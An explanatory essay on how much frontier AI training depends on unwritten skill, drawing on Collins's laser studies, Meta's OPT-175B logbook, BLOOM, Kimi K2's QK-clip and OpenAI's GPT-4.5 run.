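# Tacit knowledge in large AI training runs: how few people have it and what automation might change

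## Large training runs and tacit knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which engineers set through a training run, a continuous job spread over thousands of processors for weeks or months. During the run, the model predicts the next piece of text, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Published papers contain some of what their staff know about training, but much of the rest is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not put into words, or cannot. How far that skill limits who can build leading models, and how fast, is disputed.

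In 2024, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was leading the company's work on post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether better post-training would be a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Schulman said it was "something of a moat", because the operation is complex and needs many skilled people and "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". The strongest version of this claim is that a rival with the same chips, the same money and every published paper would still fail or succeed years later, because too few people know how to complete such a run successfully and they cannot simply tell others how.

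Schulman's claim was more limited. In the same answer, he pointed out that a smaller company can train its model on the outputs of someone else's model, or use that model as a judge, and that this "catches you up to a large extent".

### The stages of a run

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) documents a recent run in some detail, and it makes a good guide to where the skill might lie.

The first decisions concern data and architecture. Microsoft AI gathered 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from web pages, code, books and papers, and tried to exclude text written by other AI models. The network is a mixture of experts. In every second layer, a small router sends each token to 8 of 512 specialised blocks, so only about 35 billion of the model's roughly one trillion parameters are used for any one token. Some choices had little to do with quality. Nobody could guess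 from the finished recipe that the team used an OpenAI tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) because it fitted their existing tools, even though tokenizers trained in-house had given somewhat better results.

Developers next test ideas on small models, because testing every idea at full size would be too expensive. Microsoft AI built a "ladder" of models with the same proportions and different depths, starting at 365 million active parameters. For each proposed change, the team trains models of several sizes and compares the results with the unchanged version. It uses several sizes because an improvement that looks good in a small model often shrinks as compute, the amount of processing, increases.

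To compare the ladders, the team fits a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss, the number that measures how badly the model predicts:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here C is the compute used and L is the loss. A, α and E are constants fitted to the small runs, and E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited compute. The curve gives an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old design would need to reach the candidate's loss, divided by the compute the candidate used. A gain below 1 means the candidate is worse. For instance, when Microsoft AI tested putting experts in every layer, it found a gain of 0.94 measuring compute in arithmetic operations and 0.73 measuring it in time on the cluster, so the team kept the alternating layers.

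Anyone could follow much of this procedure, but the formula is very sensitive to small differences in loss. Suppose α is 0.05 and the old design's loss is 1.00 above the floor. A candidate whose loss is 0.01 lower at the same compute then has an efficiency gain of (1/0.99)^20, or about 1.22. The old design would need 22% more compute to match it, so somebody has to decide whether the 0.01 difference is real. The trials also differ from the real run. Microsoft AI does most architecture trials at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the real run used about 865, so the team is betting that what wins at one ratio wins at the other. Hidden conditions can also spoil a comparison. When the team tested ways of spreading work evenly among the experts, the conclusions could change depending on whether the software dropped tokens once an expert was full.

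The run then needs a cluster of GPUs, the processors on which most models train. Microsoft AI used about 8,000 of them in a cluster that Microsoft operates, while a startup rents what it can get. *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024) describes what Yi Tay found after leaving Google to help found Reka. Rented clusters of the same chip varied enormously. Some had only minor problems, others failed every few hours, and on some even saving a copy of the model could time out. Tay could hardly ever tell in advance which kind Reka would get. At Google, the job that trained UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, was accidentally left running for a month and never failed. Some of what looks like personal skill inside a large company may therefore be the work of a good hardware team.

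During a run, engineers watch the loss, which should fall quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it jumps instead. Such a loss spike may go away by itself or ruin the run. The engineers can wait, or they can go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and the training state) and restart with some setting changed. If they wait and the loss doesn't recover, they waste compute, but restarting unnecessarily discards good training progress. Meta's engineers kept a logbook of such decisions while training OPT-175B.

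In post-training, Microsoft AI trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens with more mathematics, science and code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to good results. The team trained three specialists this way, for scientific reasoning, coding with tools, and helpfulness and safety, and combined them into a single model. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a smaller project, Tülu 3, at the research institute Ai2. Between July and November 2024 the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Roughly 80% of the experiments used a model of 8 billion parameters and took less than a day each, so a wrong guess at that size wasted a day at most. Only a handful used the largest model, at 405 billion. In pretraining, the long first stage on raw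 text, a lab makes only a few large runs a year, so its staff get far less practice at the most expensive decisions.

### Yolo runs

The ladder is slow and expensive, so some teams skip it. In a "yolo run" (from "you only live once"), a team trains a model with many changes at once, without testing each one first. Ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 possible recipes. Testing the choices one at a time takes about ten runs but misses cases where two changes help only together or harm each other. A yolo run needs only one, but if it goes badly, nobody knows which change was to blame.

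Tay says that Reka had too little compute for systematic sweeps and relied on "gut feeling and instinct" instead. After a very small number of short trials, the company had a 21-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and in under a year it had matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, then well-known models from Google and OpenAI. Tay credits the strong prior, a sense of which recipes were worth trying, that the team had built up in earlier jobs. This is one of the best short descriptions of tacit knowledge substituting for compute. But it is a single success described by someone who took part in it, and companies whose yolo runs failed have less reason to write about them.

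Interconnects describes managing such runs as "a coveted skill" held by people who work close to the models. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei suggests that one person might do them better than another simply because they wrote the codebase. If that is typical, part of the skill is familiarity with one company's software, and that part would lose value when the person changed jobs.

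### Polanyi's idea and Collins's laser

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Tim Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes Polanyi's example that people can pick a face they know out of a million but usually cannot say how.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied tacit knowledge in laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, early in 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one using only written sources, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded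 that way, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from there.

The papers were not enough to build a working laser from, partly because their authors held things back and partly because nobody knew which details mattered. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. In *Physics Today*'s Q&A (2021), Collins recalls that builders who worked from a circuit diagram stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Builders could also think a detail mattered more than it did. One source laboratory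 passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one group found impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly well.

Collins also noted that a laboratory might still reinvent the device without any help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Similarly, a rival that cannot build a working AI model from written accounts may still be able to do it through experiments, if it has the compute.

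Training an AI model differs from building the laser in two other ways, one that makes success easier to reproduce and one that makes it harder. Much of a training run is code, which can be copied exactly, including details whose importance nobody noticed, like the laser's short lead. But success is harder to recognize. A working TEA laser made the laboratory wall smoke, while a training run can produce a model that works but is considerably worse than it should have been, with no visible sign of the problem.

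When personal contact does work, it can work quickly. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after a knock. Western groups had failed to match it for some 20 years. A Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Moscow physicist, and one of the team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. According to an essay on the blog Nintil, the physicists greased the thread holding the crystal by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear, and some people's skin worked much better than others'. Collins recommended that scientists report how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persist. Lambert's figure of 1,000 checkpoints gives that kind of information.

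### Four kinds of unwritten knowledge

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people learn it only by living among those who have it.

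The division needs some adjusting before it fits AI. Michael Lynch notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (2013) that Collins counts secrets as relational. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* lists several reasons why such knowledge stays unwritten. The holders want to keep it to themselves, writing it down takes too much effort, they teach badly, or they do not realise that it matters. An employee's departure affects a secret very differently from an unnoticed habit, so the two need separate headings. The somatic class has little to do with work at a keyboard. Its nearest counterpart in a training run is the judgment of someone who looks at a loss curve and thinks it looks wrong, which is closer to Polanyi's example of recognising a face than to riding a bicycle.

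The collective class is the most disputed. Stephen Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people understand one another explains everything that Collins's collective class is supposed to explain. For AI, a weaker version is enough, in which knowledge is spread over a team and no member has all of it. The carmaker Toyota is the usual example. According to Commoncog, rivals read the published account of its production system, hired its experts away, and still could not reproduce it. Interconnects describes a similar problem in AI companies, where large organisations do plenty of good small-scale research and then fail at "being able to put it together".

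That leaves four kinds, and each leads to different expectations.

| Kind | Imitation by outsiders | Hiring | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Newcomers stall, then catch up quickly after a leak, a publication or a rediscovery | One informed person is enough | Software inside the lab can use the secret at once; software outside must find it again |
| Knowledge nobody wrote down | Newcomers lose months to avoidable mistakes; detailed guides and shared code shorten the delay | Almost anyone who has done the work can pass it on | Logs and scripts capture it early |
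| Skill that resists words | Guides help little; newcomers need runs of their own | The skill moves with the person, at a high price | Written rules fail; learning from many recorded runs may work |
| Knowledge held by a team | Copying the method does not bring the result | Single hires disappoint; whole groups do better | Software has to take over the coordination as well as the tasks |

Real cases will not fit neatly into these rows. As Schulman points out, a newcomer that trained on a rival's outputs may have caught up without learning the skill. This is why it matters that Microsoft AI says it used no other company's model in this way. A lab that falls behind may also be short of chips rather than people, since Interconnects still ranks compute as the largest factor in success.

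Intuition is most likely to mislead on the third row, because machines can learn some skills that no one can describe. Software now recognises faces, which was Polanyi's own example of such a skill, and it learned to do so from labelled pictures without anyone writing down the rules. Polanyi also gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. No human rides that way, but Collins remarked that a fast enough robot might, and concluded that this part of riding is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that a robot's success changes nothing about what the human rider knows. That seems right as philosophy, but a forecast of automation depends on whether something else can do the task.

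To learn this skill without relying on words, a machine would need examples with known outcomes. Nintil offers a similar, still untested hypothesis about people, that a large library of worked cases could spread much of the skill that now passes from master to apprentice. A single post-training project produces hundreds of such cases, each with a score. Full-size pretraining runs are few, and their records mostly stay inside the companies that paid for them. If software does learn judgment about training this way, it should do so first for small, cheap runs and last for launching and rescuing the largest ones.

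## Meta's OPT-175B logbook: a run recorded day by day

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the 114-page logbook its engineers kept while training it. The model has been obsolete for years, but the logbook is still useful because it contains the guesses and dead ends that a paper normally leaves out. The paper on the model, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), covers the same training process in about a page.

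Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described the run at a workshop in December 2022, and *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarizes her talk. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. The team calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days if nothing broke, which left roughly two months for choosing the settings. Other people helped, and a post on the fast.ai forum, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, puts the number at nine. At a Stanford seminar, Zhang said a larger core team would have been a waste, since only one run was going at a time and each took weeks. A lab therefore needs very few people for this work, and very few learn it by doing it.

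Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook as quoted in *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that uses the run as its main example. At that rate, a job that died at midnight and stayed down until eight in the morning cost $20,000.

### October and November 2021: eleven attempts

The team spent October on about ten short-lived attempts. The first used settings from other groups in Meta's own lab, and the results were disappointing. For the second, the engineers raised the weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero, and the loss stopped falling. They then moved some settings closer to those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, reversed some of those changes, and discovered partway through that their code for splitting the model across GPUs had a bug. The bug invalidated several of the earlier comparisons. Smaller trials had also revealed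 stray escape characters in the training text. The model was getting better at predicting these characters, which lowered its loss and made it look as though it was learning.

On 5 November the team began run 11, its first serious attempt at the full job. To follow what went wrong, it helps to know two of the settings. At each step the software computes a gradient, a long list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the parameters. The learning rate sets how far to move. Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusually large gradient:

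$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its length and c is the threshold. If c is 1.0, the software shrinks a gradient of length 4 to a quarter of its size without changing its direction, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b* (Thomas, 2026) explains why large gradients occur. Even the small model GPT-2 amounts to about 48 layers of arithmetic, and a function built like that should have cliffs, where a tiny change in the parameters changes the loss enormously.

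Run 11 started with a learning rate of 0.0003, five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and became unstable within a few hundred steps. The engineers cut the rate by three quarters, then lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 and later to 1.0. They tried skipping any batch of data that produced a large gradient, which didn't help. They then changed the data, shortened the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and turned clipping off and on again. They also replaced GELU, one of the network's basic functions, with the simpler ReLU, because they suspected that a cubed term in the usual formula for GELU was growing too large.

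Some of these guesses were probably right, but nobody could tell which, because each restart began from a model already affected by the previous settings, and there was no time to run the alternatives side by side. In mid-November the team gave up on run 11 and started again from scratch. This time the engineers copied the settings in the GPT-3 paper and Megatron, Nvidia's public training code, as closely as they could, because the two sources agreed and somebody had evidently trained large models with those settings.

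### Run 12: broken machines and falling learning rates

Machines and system software caused most of the first fifteen restarts of run 12. GPUs disappeared, jobs hung without an error message, and the network library failed. According to an entry quoted in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by nharada, the cloud provider accidentally deleted the entire cluster while trying to add spare machines. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures over two months and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. They replaced over 100 machines, nearly as many as the 124 the run used (992 GPUs, eight to a machine). For each manual restart, someone paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machine, removed it and resumed from the last checkpoint. Companies have since automated much of this work.

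The numerical problems were harder, and they became serious around Thanksgiving, at the end of November. The team did most of its arithmetic in FP16, a 16-bit number format that cannot hold anything above 65,504 and rounds very small values to zero. To save the small gradients, the software multiplies the loss by a factor called the loss scale before computing them, then divides the gradients by the same factor. If something overflows, the software throws away the step and reduces the loss scale. In a healthy run the loss scale moves up and down, but in the week after Thanksgiving it kept falling to the minimum allowed, and training stopped. The engineers went back to earlier checkpoints several times, and sometimes the run got a hundred steps or so further before the same thing happened.

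The team eventually had a usable rule for choosing where to restart. When the run diverged, the loss scale tended to crash towards zero and the activations in the last layer (the numbers that the layer passes on) tended to grow suddenly. So the engineers looked for a checkpoint at which the scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink. They learned to make this judgment by watching curves, and then managed to put it into a sentence. They also lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, and thought it helped.

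The team later admitted that not everything they tried was sensible. In the middle of the run, they decided to replace the optimizer, Adam, with an older and simpler method called SGD. To save time, they imitated SGD by giving Adam extreme settings. Six restarts later, they found that one of those settings had never taken effect, so the results were meaningless. They then tried real SGD, which brought no improvement either, and returned to Adam. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues reported this episode as a switch to SGD after which progress "plateaued quickly". That is accurate, but it omits the six void attempts. Readers of the logbook can learn from those attempts to check that a setting has changed before interpreting the result.

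The engineers got the model to the end of training by repeatedly lowering the learning rate. From run 12.42 onwards, whenever the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and restarted with a lower rate. They cut it from 0.00009 to 0.00006, which was GPT-3's value, then to 0.000054 and 0.00004. At restart 12.51 they felt able to raise it to 0.00006 again, but soon had to lower it to 0.000045 and then 0.00003. The run finished on 6 January 2022 after 143,000 steps.

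In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood compares the computing time the model needed with the time that passed, and estimates that the job was running 52% to 59% of the time. The lower figure is based on 63 days from 5 November, a period that seems to include run 11. If the count starts in mid-November, when the team began the run it kept, the share is roughly two thirds, or 33 days of computing in about 50 days.

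### PaLM and the question of bad data

Google trained PaLM, a model three times the size of OPT-175B, around the same time and dealt with loss spikes differently. According to the PaLM paper (2022), the loss spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals, sometimes late in the run, even though the team was clipping gradients. The smaller versions of the model had no spikes. Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike, skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and carried on with the same settings. The loss did not spike again at that point.

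The spikes apparently came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the parameters, rather than from bad text in the batches alone. Google took the batches from around a spike and trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike occurred. It could run this test because it had made its training exactly repeatable, so the same checkpoint and data would produce identical numbers. Meta's team had nothing comparable, and some of its failures were hard to reproduce.

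If a spike requires that kind of coincidence, many different repairs should appear to work, because skipping data, lowering the learning rate and changing the clipping threshold would each disrupt the coincidence. This may be why OPT's engineers and PaLM's could each believe in their own remedy. An engineer could also stop many spikes without knowing what caused any of them. The PaLM team acknowledged that its largest model was too expensive for it to work out a principled strategy.

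The training data can contribute to spikes, though. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because those parts made spikes in the gradient more likely in trials at 1.3 billion parameters. Researchers at Ai2 later found that documents full of repeated short strings could also cause spikes.

### BLOOM's failed rehearsal

BigScience, an international group of volunteers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, kept a second public record, for its 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. BigScience (2022) announced that training had begun on 11 March 2022 on 416 GPUs of a French public supercomputer and would last three to four months. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains why so much was written down: "the hidden knowledge about how to train such models rarely gets any attention".

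The most instructive part is the preparation for BLOOM, when the group tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters and could not stop it from diverging early. The chronicles list many attempted fixes. Halving the learning rate looked promising until the loss jumped at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to come down. Changing the random seed, which alters the order of the data among other things, usually just moved the problem elsewhere in the run. This counts somewhat against the coincidence theory, or at least suggests that new coincidences will keep occurring in a badly configured run.

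One cause turned out to be a single default. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* describes how the trials could not get past the first few thousand steps until the team realised that Megatron's default spread for the initial random parameters, 0.02, was much too large for a model of this width. A formula from an older paper gave a better value:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2}{5 \times 11600}} \approx 0.0059$$

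The number 11,600 is the model's width. Meta's engineers were already using 0.006 because they had copied Megatron's settings for a 175-billion-parameter model. So the answer was already in a public file, but finding it required knowing to look at the example for the large model instead of the default. This kind of knowledge takes newcomers months to learn, though it can be written down in a single line.

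The BLOOM run itself then went almost perfectly. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a first-hand account, reports one loss spike, from which the run recovered within 200 steps. It credits cleaner data, an extra normalisation step near the input, and a switch from FP16 to bfloat16, a format that also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range of numbers. The team made all three changes together, so the success doesn't show how much each contributed. In the BLOOM paper, BigScience later acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made the extra normalisation unnecessary. According to Teague's notes, Zhang called Meta's failure to use bfloat16 an oversight.

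### QK-clip: a repair that became a rule

Going back to a checkpoint deals with an instability without fixing its cause. For one common cause, engineers now know the mechanism and have a written rule for addressing it.

The cause is in attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token affects the current one. Each layer has several attention heads. A head multiplies the current token's representation by one weight matrix to get a query, and every earlier token's representation by another to get a key. The score, or logit, for each pair is the query times the key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one.

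During training both matrices can grow, and because the score is a product, doubling both makes it four times as large. Softmax is exponential in the differences between scores, so a token that scores 10 more than another gets about 22,000 times as much attention. A head with scores in the hundreds therefore puts nearly all its attention on one token, and a slight change in the weights can shift that attention to another. The gradients become erratic, and the loss may spike or diverge.

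Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, ran into this while preparing its model Kimi K2. It wanted to use Muon, a newer optimizer that learns more from each token than Adam but pushes attention scores up more. In a trial with 53 billion parameters, the scores soon passed 1,000. The usual cure, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. It didn't suit K2, whose attention design saves memory by never writing out the full keys when the model is in use. The *Kimi K2* report (2025) gives a different rule, QK-clip, which changes the weights themselves. After each training step, the software finds the largest score S in each head. If S is no higher than a cap τ, it does nothing. Otherwise it computes

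$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{S}, \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

where W_q and W_k are the query and key weights. Suppose the cap is 100 and the largest score in a head is 400. Then γ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the software halves both sets of weights. The same pair of tokens would now score 400 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 100.

In K2, all the heads in a layer share part of each key, so shrinking that part to correct one head would also affect the others. Moonshot therefore leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ, which is a quarter in this example. Moonshot wrote this detail down, so nobody else has to discover it. Someone who understood the idea but missed the detail could easily have built a version that damaged healthy heads.

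Moonshot trained K2, with about a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens and reported no loss spikes. About 13% of the heads hit the cap of 100 at some point in the first 70,000 steps, and after that the scores stayed below it without clipping. K2 also benefited from other improvements since 2022, and nobody trained a second K2 without QK-clip, so the clean record doesn't prove that QK-clip prevented spikes at that size. The smaller trial does show that the scores had been rising toward dangerous levels.

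QK-clip greatly changes who has to know what. The OPT engineers' restart rule needed a person to look at two curves and pick a checkpoint, while QK-clip needs only a few lines of code and one number, and is applied before anything has visibly gone wrong.

However, it deals with only one cause, and other runs have had trouble for other reasons. Marin, an open project that posts its experiments online, had a loss spike in 2025 while training a 32-billion-parameter model, and the loss never returned to its earlier level. "Everyone has told us this is Bad News", the team wrote in *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, an example of how this sort of knowledge spreads by word of mouth. Tighter clipping and skipping the worst steps had not prevented the spike. Skipping the step that triggered it didn't fix the problem afterwards, and neither did switching to the Muon optimizer, so the team added QK-norm to the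 architecture partway through training.

In a different Marin run, *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, the loss crept up near the end because the output layer had become unstable. The gradient there had exploded long before the loss rose, so anyone watching only the loss would have noticed the problem late. Adding a small penalty on the size of the output scores, known as z-loss, fixed it.

Sometimes the right response is still to do nothing. The 7-billion-parameter run in *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* had a series of spikes, but the team let it continue because it always recovered, and later blamed an unlucky random start. In February 2026, Thomas was still dealing with three spikes in a hobby project the size of GPT-2. It seems that well-resourced teams can now avoid most instability by design, while anyone who departs from a proven recipe, or doesn't have one, should expect it.

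### What a reader could learn from the logbook

Readers praised the logbook from the start. On Hacker News, nharada called it "the true secret sauce", meaning the tricks that nobody usually publishes. Wolfe wrote in *Understanding the Open Pre-Trained Transformers (OPT) Library* that the logbook's details let practitioners "exactly replicate the training process". Meta AI was more modest, hoping it would help newcomers to the field.

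The modest version of the claim is well supported. Someone who read the logbook before a first large run would know to test the code for splitting the model, keep spare machines ready, avoid FP16, begin with a published learning rate, and record why each setting changed as well as what happened. Remedies did spread through written accounts. Later in 2022, the developers of WeLM, a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters, described restarting about 100 steps before a spike and skipping 200 batches, much as Google had. They also lowered the learning rate and reset the loss scale, as Meta had.

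Wolfe's claim is much too strong. Repeating the run exactly would require the same machines to fail at the same moments, and even that wouldn't be enough without Google's kind of repeatable training. More importantly, the logbook records what the engineers decided but often gives little basis for deciding the next case. According to Teague's notes, the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. The lessons also didn't carry over neatly between model sizes, and the team found a sibling model with 66 billion parameters more unstable than the one with 175 billion. At the Stanford seminar, someone asked how to tell whether a failure came from a bug, a bad setting or broken hardware. Zhang had no general method beyond trial and error, and expected much of what the team had learned about its GPUs to be useless on the next generation.

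The logbook also has a limit unrelated to tacit knowledge, because it mostly records efforts to keep the run going, and a run can finish and still produce a mediocre model. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 when given a task without examples, but fell behind when given a few examples. Its text collection held about 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion meant repeating much of it. When a member of the Stanford audience asked what Zhang would change, Zhang chose far more data and described the settings that fill so many of the logbook's pages as minor by comparison.

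## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5: a first attempt and a repeat compared

Meta's engineers knew that a model the size of OPT-175B could work, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, and they could copy many of its settings. OpenAI had no such example for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". OpenAI published no logbook, but that April its chief executive, Sam Altman, recorded a conversation with three people who had worked on the run. They were Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side, Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam, who works on learning more from limited data.

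Altman asked how small a team from OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4, and Paino thought five to ten people could do it. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. The contrast could mean that very few people have the skill, or that OpenAI had already built most of the skill into its tools.

### Two years of preparation

According to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The goal was a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, which meant roughly ten times the compute or the equivalent in better methods. By OpenAI's convention, each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times more compute than the last. Half a step is therefore the square root of 100, or 10 times, hence the name GPT-4.5.

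About a year before the real run, the team began its de-risking runs, trials that test whether a change will still work at full scale. Several were very large. The engineers started from a configuration close to GPT-4's, which they understood well and knew was stable, then added changes in a careful order and checked that the gain from each one lasted as the models grew. When something broke, they had a short list of possible causes, which Meta's engineers lacked during run 11. Even so, parts of GPT-4.5 scaled differently than the team had expected from the trials.

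Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough GPUs, so the team had to spread the run over several. In ordinary training, each processor computes gradients for its share of the data, and all of them must combine their results before any can take the next step. The slowest machine or connection therefore delays the whole run, and connections between clusters are usually much slower than those inside one. The machine-learning and systems teams worked on the design together for six to nine months before the launch, because the network and memory limited which architectures they could train efficiently.

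More machines also mean more breakdowns. Suppose a GPU fails once every five years on average. Among 10,000 GPUs, one will fail about every 4.4 hours, and among 100,000, about every 26 minutes. Tootoonchian said failures are especially common early in the life of a new generation of hardware, before engineers have learned its faults. At first the team's status tracker showed the run ending in about two years. The estimate came down as the engineers fixed problems, and one group of fixes sped up training so much that the whole team's mood changed.

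OpenAI started the run knowing that some of these problems were unsolved. Tootoonchian said the teams "almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues", because waiting for a perfect system would delay the work unreasonably. Someone has to judge which problems can wait, though engineers may not know at launch whether a fault only slows training or corrupts the parameters. A fault that only slows training is fairly safe to leave, since a later fix recovers the speed, but corruption is far more dangerous because it carries over into every later checkpoint.

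### The torch.sum bug

During the run, the engineers investigated several crashes and wrong results that seemed unrelated. Some of the crashes happened only once in a hundred or a thousand steps. OpenAI had built monitoring systems to help distinguish between broken hardware, corrupted data and bugs in its own code, but these symptoms still fit several explanations.

Tootoonchian's team refused to dismiss a crash that happened every thousand steps, even though the software could simply resume from a checkpoint each time. This was sensible, because a fault that sometimes crashes a program may at other times give a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

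The engineers then voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one, an error in torch.sum, got the fewest votes. This function adds up a list of numbers and is part of PyTorch, a public library that a huge number of AI developers use, so an error in something so basic seemed very unlikely. OpenAI also hardly used the function, because the team had written most of its heavy computation in Triton, a language for GPU code, and used PyTorch's own functions only in a few corner cases where speed didn't matter much.

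In one of those corner cases, OpenAI's code took a path through torch.sum that most users never reach. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) explains that certain rare patterns in the data then made the function access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Such an error can stop the program at once, or it can read or overwrite the number at that address. The effect depends on what was stored there, so a single fault can look like a crash in one place and bad arithmetic in another. The failures also seemed random because patterns in the data triggered them.

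An engineer eventually found the fault by reading the code and noticing that OpenAI did use this rare path. The team corrected the line, and all the open bugs disappeared together.

People often tell this story as proof that large runs need experienced staff. It is, but the vote also shows that experienced people can misjudge a cause together, because a group of very experienced engineers ranked the true one last. Their reasoning was sensible, since new code is usually more likely to be at fault than an old public library. Experience helped in other ways. The team knew that a rare crash was worth weeks of work, and someone knew the company's code well enough to recognise an unusual path through it. Anyone can adopt a rule of investigating rare crashes, but recognising that path took familiarity with one company's software, as in Jason Wei's remark about yolo runs.

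OpenAI later had the opposite problem in Rockset, a database system, where two separate faults looked like one. OpenAI said its engineers began by studying a few crashes closely and ruling out explanations one at a time. They made progress only after collecting complete data on all the crashes. InfoQ (2026) reported that they thought this mattered more than "deep knowledge of the details". A database is much simpler to study than a training run, but the case suggests that good records can replace some of what looks like diagnostic talent.

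Records would help less with monitoring the run day to day. The team spent much of the run looking at loss curves and other noisy signals, which one member compared to "reading tea leaves". About half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine, and the team took this as a sign that it was being paranoid enough. A newcomer would have no way to know whether that was a good rate of false alarms.

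### What five to ten people would inherit

Altman's remark about "hundreds of people" and "almost all of OpenAI's effort" was about GPT-4.5, according to Deciphr AI's notes, while Paino's estimate was about GPT-4. The credits in OpenAI's GPT-4 report give a fairer starting point. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023) counted 284 different names across 815 role listings, or almost three roles each. But many of those roles were in evaluating the model and analysing its results, and Paino was estimating only the team needed to train a model to GPT-4's level. Comparing 284 people with ten therefore exaggerates how many fewer people a repeat would need.

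Paino said that OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre, using work from the GPT-4.5 project, and that this run took far fewer people.

The small team would start with code built for a run about ten times larger. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* directly links the smaller team to this new system. The team would also have text that colleagues had already collected and cleaned, and good ways to measure progress. A model trained on most of the internet may have memorised the public tests, so OpenAI also checks how well its models predict internal company code that it knows is not online. OpenAI's team found this to be its best test.

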